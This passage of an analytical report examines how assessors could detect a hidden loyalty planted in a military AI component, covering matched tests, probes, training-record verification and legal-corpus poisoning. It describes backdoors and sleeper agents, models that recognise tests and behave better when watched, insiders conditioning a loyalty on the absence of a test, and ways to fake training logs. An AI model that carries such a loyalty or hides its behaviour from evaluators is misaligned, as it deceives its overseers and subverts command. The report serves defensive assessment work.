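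Success depended heavily on how the researchers had built the target. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on the easier models, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest. An assessor cannot know which kind an insider would have built, though a competent insider would presumably aim for the hard kind. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because in a real assessment a wrong guess would mean accusing somebody of working for A.

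Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator could fail even when a tool turned up good evidence. Sometimes it didn't use the tool enough, sometimes it couldn't distinguish the evidence from the noise, and sometimes it had the evidence but drew no conclusion. Haiku 4.5 was a small model when it came out in October 2025. Much stronger investigators are now available, so these success rates probably understate what an auditor could do today, although whoever plants the loyalty can use stronger models too.

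### A matched test for A and B

An assessor of the component can avoid much of this guesswork because the suspicion is specific. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a thorough evaluation would test the model on a prioritised list of beneficiaries, in situations where their interests are at stake, with matched controls. For the brigade, that means writing disputes that are identical except for who the parties are.

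The assessor writes four versions of the succession dispute, swapping A and B between the two roles and between the two commands. One role is the deputy, who relies on the standing order, and the other is the rival, who relies on the memorandum. All other wording stays the same, including the dates and the alleged defect in the memorandum. The last three columns show whose order would prevail if the component had one fixed leaning and never referred a case to a human.

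| Version | Deputy | Sends the brigade | Loyal to A | Always prefers the deputy | Always prefers barracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A | B |
| 2 | B | A | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | A | B | A |

Version 1 describes the crisis the insider expects. In that version, a model loyal to A would give the same answer as one that reads the standing order strictly, and only versions 2 and 4 distinguish the two. The assessor should also vary which claimant the text mentions first, because that can affect a language model's answer.

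A real component would make scattered errors and refer many cases to a human, so the assessor has to count how often the answers differ and which deputy they favour. Suppose the assessor takes 200 different disputes and compares version 1 of each, where deputy A sends the brigade, with version 4, where deputy B does. The law is the same in both versions, so the answers should match. Suppose they differ in 12 disputes, and in 11 of those A gets the better answer, for instance "obey" where B gets "refer". If the names made no difference, each of the 12 would be as likely to favour B as A. Ordinary mistakes would rarely favour A that often, because the chance of 11 or more out of 12 is (12 + 1) ÷ 2¹², or 13 in 4,096, which is about 0.3 percent.

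The result would show favouritism but not its cause. A may have a long public record of careful legal opinions and B a record of defying judges, and the model may have learned this from the news. Testing other officials with similar records would help distinguish this explanation from a hidden loyalty. However, a close ally of A would be a poor control, because a model that favoured both of them might look even-handed. Lamerton and Roger built one less precise model whose loyalty also activated for other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, mostly for those politically close to the intended beneficiary.

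B is not really the deputy, so versions 2 and 4 contradict the register of office-holders. If the component can look up the register, the contradiction may change its answer for reasons unrelated to loyalty. The assessor should therefore run the test on a sealed copy of the whole system, with its register and legal corpus altered to fit each version. Testing the model alone would be quicker but would leave out the search software.

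### How many tests are enough

The matched test depends on the assessor having guessed both the beneficiary and the activation condition. If the assessor has to search for the pair, the number of audits grows quickly. With 40 possible beneficiaries, 50 possible conditions and 20 runs of each combination, the search takes 40 × 50 × 20 = 40,000 audits. Repeating each one with the names swapped doubles that to 80,000.

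Lamerton and Roger consider this brute-force search impractical for even a moderately broad set of suspicions, and recommend ranking the candidates first. But their audits were long conversations, while a question to the component is short. If each question took a minute of machine time, 40,000 would take about 28 days on one machine or 17 hours on 40 machines, which a defence ministry could afford.

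Twenty runs are more than enough if the assessor has reproduced the condition exactly. Even four runs would have a less than 1 percent chance of missing a loyalty that activates 70 percent of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081). The extra runs are for tests that only resemble the condition. In one of Lamerton and Roger's diluted models, Petri brought out the loyalty in just 15 percent of its audits, even when given both the beneficiary and the condition. At that rate, 20 runs would have about a 4 percent chance of missing it (0.85²⁰ ≈ 0.039).

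Knowing which conditions to test is a bigger problem than machine time. An insider can make the loyalty depend on several circumstances at once, such as a vacant post, a weekend, an order involving the capital and a legislature in session. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 20 times for each of 40 possible beneficiaries takes 819,200 runs. If the loyalty also depends on an eleventh circumstance that nobody thought of, all of those runs could fail to reveal it.

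More tests also produce more false alarms. A result with a 0.3 percent chance of arising by luck is strong evidence if the assessor planned from the start to test for loyalty to A. If the assessor runs the same test for 40 officials, there is about a 12 percent chance of getting at least one such result from a component with no hidden loyalty. The usual remedy is to treat the first result as a lead and repeat the test for that official with new disputes.

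Random testing does not require the assessor to guess what triggers the loyalty, but random cases rarely include a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger is present in one of 10,000 cases and the loyalty then activates 70 percent of the time. Each random case has a 0.00007 chance of revealing the loyalty, and the chance that 3,000 cases all miss it is (1 − 0.00007)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 81 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the assessor would need about 43,000 cases. A component that made ordinary mistakes in 1 percent of cases would make about 430 of them in a test that size, and the assessor would have to recognise that one wrong "obey" was not an ordinary mistake. Targeted tests are a much better use of the same effort, provided that somebody has thought hard about what an insider would want.

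A department can also rely less on finding the loyalty by limiting what the model is permitted to do. In *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026) suggest that defence and intelligence users test AI systems on questions close to their real work and use the wrong answers to decide which permissions to remove. Their example is an assistant that summarises classified notes, some of which have no classification marking. They would bar the assistant from editing the notes and from summarising unmarked lines, because several of the wrong answers involve guessing a missing marking or ignoring its absence.

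The same idea fits the brigade fairly well. If the right answer to a contested succession is nearly always "refer", ordinary software could send every case with two claimants to a human, whatever the model answered. A planted "obey" would then have no effect in the one situation the insider cared about. The insider would instead have to make the system overlook the second claimant, or influence the human who receives the referral.

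### Looking inside the model

White-box tests might reduce the need to guess what activates a loyalty, since the loyalty has to exist somewhere in the weights even when it is inactive. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) reports the best-known early result from white-box testing, which was encouraging. A probe, which is a very simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could tell almost perfectly when such a model was about to misbehave.

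The probe did this while the model was processing a prompt that contained the trigger, so it worked as an alarm but didn't find the trigger. A department could run a similar probe alongside the component during a crisis and hold back any "obey" that set it off. Before deployment, the probe would help only if one of the assessor's disputes happened to activate the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger hope that probes will succeed where their own tests failed, but they note that it's still an open question whether the result carries over to models trained to resist detection.

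Later results have been mixed. Some of the successful teams in the 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the same kind of tool gave their AI investigator little help on any type of model. On one of the easier groups of models, white-box tools on average raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. Another tool, which pushed the model's internal activity toward honesty, cut the investigator's success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 percent. The best black-box tools beat all the white-box ones.

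This test measured how well one small AI model could use the tools, and a skilled human team might get more out of them. The result still gives some reason to doubt that access to the weights is enough to determine whether a model has a hidden loyalty.

According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, assessors looking for a hidden loyalty have a clear enough target, which is whether the model treats one person as having a special claim on its actions, compared with similar people. Versions 1 and 4 of the matched disputes differ only in their names, so an assessor can compare the model's internal activity on the two and check what else changed. But any model trained on news coverage will represent A and B differently, and it may be hard to separate a loyalty to A from ordinary knowledge about A. A narrow loyalty that works like a reflex may also leave less of a trace than a broad one.

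*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December 2026, describes the current position of Anthropic, which has one of the largest teams working on such methods. The team has moved away from trying to account fully for how a model works and towards tools that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have made progress, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the model's developer takes that view, a military assessor shouldn't accept a clean white-box result as proof that a component has no hidden loyalty.

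Even so, the need for these tools is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. An assessor who relies on the component's stated reasons for siding with A will probably learn less from them with each new version.

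### What the undetectability theorem proves

Some backdoors provably cannot be detected by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves two main theorems about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

Their first theorem covers black-box tests. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that every signed military order also relies on. If they do, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier that responds only to inputs carrying a hidden mark, which nobody can produce without the attacker's secret key. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. Running more tests, or cleverer ones, doesn't help unless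 the number is so large that no computer could run them.

The second theorem covers white-box tests but applies to far fewer models. It concerns a training method called random Fourier features, in which part of the model consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses those numbers dishonestly. If a mathematical problem related to modern cryptography is as hard as specialists believe, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from an honest one, even with access to all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a similar construction for a simple kind of neural network. They did not extend the proof to large language models, which are much more complicated and in which training changes nearly all the weights.

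The theorems imply that no black-box test can show that a model is free of every kind of backdoor, and the second theorem makes it unwise to assume that white-box tests always could. But the theorems do not show that a loyalty to A is undetectable. The backdoors they describe are hidden by a secret key, and can be used only if someone who has the key gets a marked input to the model at the right moment. A loyalty that activates whenever A and B claim the same post has no such protection, because its trigger is an ordinary situation that an assessor can write into a test.

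An insider who wanted the stronger protection would have to place the mark in a message during the crisis, or find an accomplice to do it, and either would add another log entry. The department can make this harder by having ordinary software reduce each incoming order to a short standard form before the model reads it, which leaves little room for a mark.

### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic above assumes that the component behaves in a test as it would in a crisis, but it may not. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of bad behaviour dropped to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed the internal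 activity associated with recognising a test, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. They consider this suppression a partial fix, so the true rate could have been higher.

Nobody had planted anything in Sonnet 4.5, but an insider who wants a loyalty to survive testing can make the absence of a test one of its activation conditions. Lamerton and Roger did something like this. The conditions they described to their automated auditor included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. Suppose a component recognised nine tests in ten and the loyalty stayed inactive in those tests. A loyalty that activates in 70 percent of real cases would then appear in only 7 percent of tests, and 20 runs would have a 23 percent chance of missing it. If every test had the same giveaway, such as a date in the past, more runs would not solve the problem.

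Developers treat this as an open problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The company still judges the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include a hidden loyalty, to be low. That judgement covers only Anthropic's own models and security, so a department buying from several suppliers would need one for each.

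Real use is easier to imitate for the legal-judgment component than for a general chatbot, which meets every sort of user. The component reads orders in a fixed format, so an assessor can copy real traffic and change only the names. The sealed copy of the system should also have a plausible clock, a normal volume of other messages and a register that agrees with the dispute. Even so, a dead secretary with two rival successors is a very unusual situation, and a capable model might reasonably suspect an exercise. Armed forces do hold exercises on such scenarios, and running the tests inside one would at least give the component the same inputs as the staff. It would also be worth repeating the matched disputes with test recognition suppressed, as Anthropic did, and checking whether A wins more or less often.

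### The access an assessor needs

Which of these tests an assessor can run depends on what the developer and the department provide. The matched test needs only prompts and answers, but it needs a great many, all from the exact version in service. Several of the best black-box tools need control over the raw text that the model reads, which a commercial chat service may not allow. Probes, and methods that stop the model from recognizing a test, need access to its weights or at least its internal activity. The assessor also needs an earlier or unaltered version for comparison. Lamerton and Roger had one, and it showed them that an unaltered model seemed to have a hidden loyalty in 70 percent of its audits.

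Two developers have recently given outsiders much more access than before. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The qualities Anthropic wants in an evaluator include expertise, part of which is understanding how tests can mislead, and independence, which rules out owning shares in the company. Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian-language news report, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (2026), gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove material in certain narrow categories, such as customer data or details of how its models are built.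 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), an early report from inside the company, shows that the published version of an outside assessment can omit important evidence. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, not hidden loyalties. Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. A department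 reading the published version would have to take the conclusions largely on METR's word. For a military component, it should insist on seeing the full evidence, under whatever secrecy rules apply.

Embedded assessors would be well placed to test for a loyalty planted during training, since they work where it would be planted and can ask the people involved. But because they work so closely with the staff, an insider may hear which officials and disputes the tests involve, and could train the model to behave on exactly those. The assessors should therefore keep some of the test disputes secret from everyone at the company, including the managers who invited them in.

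They would also see only the developer's half of the system, so the department needs its own assessors with the same freedom. Besides owning no shares, these assessors must not depend on A or B for their jobs, and they must be able to send their report to someone outside the dispute, such as a legislative committee or an inspector general. If the deputy's office had to clear the report, a finding that the component favoured A might never get out.

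## Checking the training data and the training record

A component that passes every test may still be loyal to A, because the insider may have chosen an activation condition that no assessor thought of. However, anyone who planted a loyalty during training had to use files that the developer should still have. The insider could have put the planted material in the declared training data, where an assessor can read it. If the insider instead kept it out of the records, then the records don't describe the run that produced the weights, and an assessor who uses them to repeat part of that run may get a different result. The assessor therefore has to read what the developer declares and check that it is true.

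### The records to demand

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "training transcript" for a model's training data, code and saved checkpoints. An assessor of the legal-judgment component needs a slightly longer list:

- The base model, meaning the existing model that the developer started from, with its hash, its supplier and the date it arrived.
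- Every dataset, with its hash and its source. If another AI model wrote the data, the record should identify that model and include the instructions it received.
- The training code and settings, including the random seeds and the order in which the model saw the data.
- Intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, together with the other numbers that the software needs to resume from that exact point.
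- The graders or reward models. These score the model's practice answers during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that makes high-scoring answers more likely.
- The name of the person who made each change, the date, and the name of whoever approved it.

Graders are easy to overlook. A grader that scored "obey" slightly higher whenever A sent the order could teach the model to favour A, even if no document in the training data praised A.

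The names in the training record matter most when nothing in the data looks wrong. If a government lawyer contributed 300 defensible model answers that all favour the standing order of succession, no scan of the data would flag them. Only the record of who asked for them, and when, could provide a clue to a motive.

The developer should send the hashes to an outside body during training, so that its own staff can't rewrite these records afterwards. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this after each pass through the data, combining the hashes of all the checkpoints from that pass into one short value. The outside body then stores almost nothing, and any later change to a checkpoint creates a mismatch with that value.

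### How few documents an insider needs

The assessor may be looking for very few planted documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 such documents through the training data to make each model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

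Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents were just 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the planted documents were about as long as the others, the training set held about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 100,000 would have had only about a 15 percent chance of including a planted one. Software can check every document, but it also has to be able to identify the planted ones, and the AI monitor that Lamerton and Roger ran on their training data probably missed more than half of the planted conversations.

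Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to its job. They planted a trigger that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The trigger's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They did not test whether a backdoor planted early would survive all the later stages of a realistic training process. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

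These were simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger used their 7-billion-weight model to measure how much more data a loyalty needs. They first trained the model with a fixed-trigger backdoor, which made it declare its love for the politician when it saw one odd sentence. The backdoor took hold between 640 and 832 training examples and worked every time by 896. The loyalty needed the full set of about 60,000 conversations to activate roughly 70 percent of the time.

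They attribute the gap to the complexity of the behaviour. Some of the 60,000 conversations were counter-examples that taught the model when to do nothing. Even the simple backdoor needed more data to misfire less often on ordinary inputs. Its misfire rate fell from 21 percent after about 1,000 examples to 1 percent after 16,000.

A loyalty in the legal-judgment component would probably need an amount of data between these two. The model has to recognise a contested succession, which takes some understanding, but it only has to answer "obey". Nobody has published a figure for that case, and an assessor shouldn't assume the insider needed tens of thousands of examples.

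### Data that looks harmless

In 2025 researchers described subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait by training on text that another model wrote and that has no visible connection to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights, using a common method called LoRA that uses less computation, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also tended to disappear when they used the model in a different setting from its training.

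That is fairly reassuring about accidents, but less so about an insider who can try many settings and keep the one that works. Nief and colleagues also tested only open-weight models, while the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI has not published.

Reading a dataset can therefore give an assessor grounds for suspicion, but it cannot show that the data is safe. The assessor also needs to know where the data came from. If a developer used an AI model to write 10,000 practice disputes, that model could have passed on a preference for A that no reader would notice, so the model needs its own assessment. It may be simpler to have a model from an unrelated supplier write the disputes again.

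### Re-running part of the training

Reading the declared data is useful only if the developer trained on it. Repeating the entire training run would check this, but it would take as much computation as the original, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for enforcing rules on large training runs. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) described a method that needs less computation, which is to hash the training data, save checkpoints during training and check only some of the steps between them.

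*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) developed this idea into a scheme that most later work builds on. The developer logs checkpoints and a list of the data used between them. The assessor loads one checkpoint, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A match shows that this segment of the record is accurate, within the margin of error the assessor allows. It doesn't verify segments that nobody repeated or show that the data was clean.

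An insider could also log a legitimate training run and then deliver the weights from a different one. Nguyen and colleagues describe this gap in their own scheme and a remedy that takes little effort. The end of each logged segment must match the start of the next, and the end of the last must match the delivered model. An assessor can check these matches by comparing hashes.

The 2021 scheme was designed to catch someone who steals a finished model and falsely claims to have trained it. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that such a person could exploit the scheme's margin of error to fake an acceptable log, using a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. They also showed that an attacker could steer the check towards harmless steps, because the scheme chose which steps to check by picking the largest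 changes in the weights. They concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure until researchers understand the mathematics of training much better. An insider at the developer is in a stronger position than a thief, because the developer has already carried out a genuine training run and the insider needs to falsify only a small part of its record.

Choi and colleagues set a stricter standard, called proof-of-training-data. An assessor should be able to tell from a log which data produced the weights, even if someone with plenty of computing power tries to fake it. In their scheme, a hash of the dataset determines the random starting weights and the order of the data, so nobody can choose either to support a false log. The scheme also relies on a model briefly doing better on text it has just seen than on similar text it hasn't. By testing each checkpoint on a 1 percent sample of the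 data it had supposedly just learned from, they could detect skipped or invented training with about 1.3 percent of the computing power used for the original training.

This method works well for showing that the declared data was used in training, but an assessor looking for tampering mostly wants to know whether any other data was used. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and cannot detect a backdoor. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of that data during training and nobody can hash it beforehand.

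Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tested versions of these checks against an attacker who knew the rules and nudged a language model's training towards chosen wrong answers. The attack succeeded 86 percent of the time with or without the data-memory check. The 2021 method blocked every attempt when the assessor compared weights after each training step, but none when the assessor compared them only every 2,000 steps. Their own method compares gradients, the corrections that training applies to the weights, and it blocked every attempt at both intervals. Re-running 5 percent of the training in this way added 14.3 percent to the total computation. These results are good, but the method's designers chose the attacks themselves and trained only a small part of a 4-billion-weight model.

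### Runs that do not repeat exactly

All of these schemes allow a margin of error because two runs of the same training rarely give identical weights, even without tampering. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the answer. On a chip that keeps seven digits, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 comes to 1 if the chip does the subtraction first. If it starts with the last two terms, the 1 disappears in rounding and the total is 0. Graphics chips split long sums among thousands of small processors, and the order in which the partial results are added can vary from run to run.

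A forger can exploit this margin to avoid detection. On the scale Nguyen and colleagues used, an error of 1 means the logged result is off by as much as the whole segment should have moved the weights. For their image classifier, the largest error they would accept ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a segment passed with an error of 0.58 against a limit of 0.65, even though the forger had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

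Repeating the training exactly would remove the problem, because the assessor could then compare checkpoint hashes and allow no margin. A single undeclared document would normally change the next checkpoint's hash. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) achieved exact repetition by training at higher precision and logging how the developer's machine rounded its numbers, so that an auditor's machine could round them the same way. The method slows training and takes a lot of storage.

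Repeatable training has advanced quickly since then. *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly train large language models so that the results repeat to the last bit, although this can cut training speed by up to 37.9 percent, and it presents methods that recover part of the loss. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, repeats exactly from end to end. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes fully repeatable reinforcement learning by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company. A department buying a legal-judgment component now has good reason to require exactly repeatable training in the contract, at least for the fine-tuning that teaches a general model to judge orders.

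### How much to re-run

Suppose the developer's log divides the training into 200 segments, and the assessor re-runs a random 5 percent of them, or ten. If the insider falsified one segment, the chance that it is among the ten is 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percent. If the insider falsified ten, the chance that all of the assessor's choices miss them is

(190 ÷ 200) × (189 ÷ 199) × … × (181 ÷ 191) ≈ 0.59,

so the assessor catches at least one about 41 percent of the time. This assumes that a re-run always exposes a falsified segment, which requires exact repetition or a tight margin.

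If ten of the 200 training segments were falsified, the assessor would have to re-run 51 segments, about a quarter of the training, to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If only one were falsified, the same chance would require re-running 190.

Random checks are therefore good at catching someone who skipped much of the training to save money, but they will probably miss someone who altered one small part of it. Nguyen and colleagues put the chance of catching a single tampered segment in their experiments at 1.5 to 12 percent, and an insider may need to tamper with only one. If the largest model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues had been trained in 200 equal segments, all 250 documents placed in one segment would have made up about 0.03 percent of its text. Even if that segment were re-run, the effect might be too small to detect, because the comparison allows a margin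 of error.

Su and colleagues propose to compensate for light checking by having the training company pay a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. In their worked example, with 5 percent of the training run checked, a deposit of about $493 is enough. But they also say the deposit must cover any private benefit the cheater hopes to gain, and no deposit would cover the benefit of deciding who commands an army.

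The assessor can improve the odds of detecting tampering by re-running all of the fine-tuning, including every segment that used legal texts or model answers. This is feasible because fine-tuning usually takes far less computing than the original training. The assessor can then check randomly chosen segments of the rest, but should draw them only after the developer has handed over the hashes for the entire run. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a developer who sees the final draw before training ends can falsify the remainder without risk.

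### Logs kept by the hardware

Re-running can test only the training that the developer declares. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that training chips log occasional snapshots of the weights they hold, and that the developer then provide a training transcript that accounts for each snapshot. An undeclared round of fine-tuning could leave a snapshot that fits no transcript. The logs would not show whether the declared data was clean, and a very short run might fall between two snapshots.

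Attestation uses special hardware to produce signed evidence of which software and weights a machine was running, so an assessor can tie a checkpoint to the code that made it without repeating the training. Su and colleagues consider this efficient but incomplete, since recent research has found ways to attack AI workloads even inside protected hardware. The alternative is a cryptographic proof that every calculation was correct, which would not require trust in the chip, but they judge that such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models.

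### The inherited base model

Most of these checks take the base model as given. Su and colleagues assume that everyone already accepts the starting weights, and their scheme verifies only what the training company did next. If the component's developer began with another company's model, an assessor could re-run every step of the fine-tuning, find no discrepancy, and still miss a backdoor inherited from that model. The *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that a planted behaviour can survive standard safety training.

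A supplier can publish its training records. The makers of Pythia, a family of research models, published their complete code, intermediate checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. This let Souly and colleagues resume training a 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model from its halfway point. A commercial supplier is much less likely to publish all this, because its data and methods are valuable and may expose it to copyright claims. Many suppliers release only the weights, which lets an assessor test the model but not check how it was made. With a closed model, even the fine-tuning is hard to verify, because the method in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* works only if the supplier shows the auditor the weights.

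A department could make access to the training data and training record a condition of purchase. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. The supplier's data and weights would stay on the cluster, and the assessor would take away only hashes and results. This arrangement is more realistic for a new model than for one finished years ago without saved checkpoints.

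If the supplier refuses, the assessor can still draw some conclusions from when the base model's training ended. A model whose training ended before A was a public figure is very unlikely to contain a loyalty to A by name. It could still contain a loyalty to A's party or to a foreign government that prefers A, or a backdoor that would work for anyone who learned the trigger. The assessor should list the base model as unverified and find out who chose it, when, and which other models that person turned down.

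## Keeping the legal corpus authentic and complete

Altering the legal corpus can make a component favor A even if nobody has tampered with its weights. Lawyers, clerks and administrators keep changing the corpus long after training ends.

### How a retrieved text becomes an answer

The component looks up the law before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software cuts every document in the corpus into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When A's order arrives, the software converts the legal question in the same way, finds the few passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and pastes them into the model's prompt. With a corpus of 200,000 documents, the prompt might include only ten paragraphs.

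Designers want the model to rely on the legal text in its corpus because its own knowledge of the law goes out of date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models on 115 questions about German statutes that had changed after the models' training ended. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached the right outcome 24 percent of the time from memory, and 87 percent when software supplied the text in force on the relevant date. But a model that relies on its corpus will also rely on any text in it that has been altered.

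An insider could alter the corpus in A's favour in at least five ways:

| Change | How it could favour A | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| **False text** | A forged presidential memorandum cancels the one B relies on. | It has no valid signature, and the president's office has no record of it. |
| **Omitted text** | The standing order of succession is in the corpus, but a later amendment that took the deputy off the list is missing. | An index of all texts in force, kept outside the department. |
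| **Wrong effective date** | B's memorandum carries a start date a week after the secretary's death. | The date in the signed original. |
| **Changed ranking of authorities** | A label puts a departmental directive that favours A on the same level as a presidential memorandum. | A written rule on which texts prevail, and the edit history of the labels. |
| **Biased summary** | The summary of B's memorandum describes the alleged defect but leaves out the clause that answers it. | A comparison with the full text. |

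### Experiments with false texts

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) described the first attack on the documents such a system draws on. When five false texts per target question were added to a database of millions, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 90 percent of the questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needed only one text per question. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) found in tests that a single planted passage could reproduce most of the successful attacks by itself. As with training data, a random sample of the corpus is therefore unlikely to include the planted document.

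Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, tested the effect of planted rules on a simulated battlefield system with 60 rules, 20 of them rules of engagement. For each command, the model received the three closest rules, and one planted rule was among them for 17 of 20 commands. The researchers did not measure whether planted rules changed the model's decisions. Their filter kept every planted rule from reaching the model, but it works by detecting rules that look unlike the genuine ones, so a government lawyer might get a false rule past it by drafting the rule in the usual form.

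Altered legal texts can severely reduce the accuracy of a model's answers. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) tested seven models on 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU law affects another. The models scored between 68 and 97.5 percent with the true texts, but between 13 and 32 percent with subtly altered ones. Guessing among the four options would have scored about 25 percent. The alterations changed dates, exceptions or the relation between two laws without ever stating the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70.5 percent with no texts at all and 14 percent with altered ones, although the instructions allowed it to disregard anything that looked misleading. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones with altered texts. The models date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones may be less easily misled, but using a stronger model clearly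 isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself.

In a 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He ran similar tests on British building guidance. False passages changed the answer to the attacker's value for 33 of 150 questions, a much lower rate than in *PoisonedRAG*. But the system repeated fabricated amendment notices in all 18 answers that tested them, often beside a figure that was still correct. This is worrying for disputes about whether a memorandum amended an order. Wrong answers also sounded almost as confident as right ones, so a duty officer couldn't have told them apart by tone.

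### Missing texts, wrong dates and false labels

Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the model's input looks wrong. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three fairly small models could tell if something was absent from a record. In half the cases the record was incomplete or covered too little, so the right answer was "unknown". By default, the models wrongly concluded in 37 to 76 percent of those cases that the thing did not exist. Telling them to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced this error to between 12 and 31 percent, but they then gave fewer of the negative answers that the evidence did justify. This is a good trade-off for the legal-judgment component, since an unnecessary "unknown" only sends the case to a human.

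A genuine text with the wrong dates can mislead a model just as a forged one can. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) showed models real documents that no longer applied, about a third of them legal. When told to follow the document, four open-weight models abandoned between 17 and 91 percent of the answers they had got right without it, depending on the model and the subject. Adding the current date barely helped, but stating when the old text had stopped applying helped a great deal, and the larger Qwen model then switched to the current rule in all 50 test cases. The researchers used only true end dates, but a false end date on B's memorandum would probably be just as effective at making a model disregard it.

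Models also make mistakes about dates that nobody has altered. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the facts of real Chinese civil cases from the years after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Every model scored above 70 percent on cases governed by the new code and below 25 percent on cases governed by older law, where most errors came from applying the new code to old events. This preference for newer law would ordinarily help B, whose memorandum is the later document, but it might help A if an insider added something even later.

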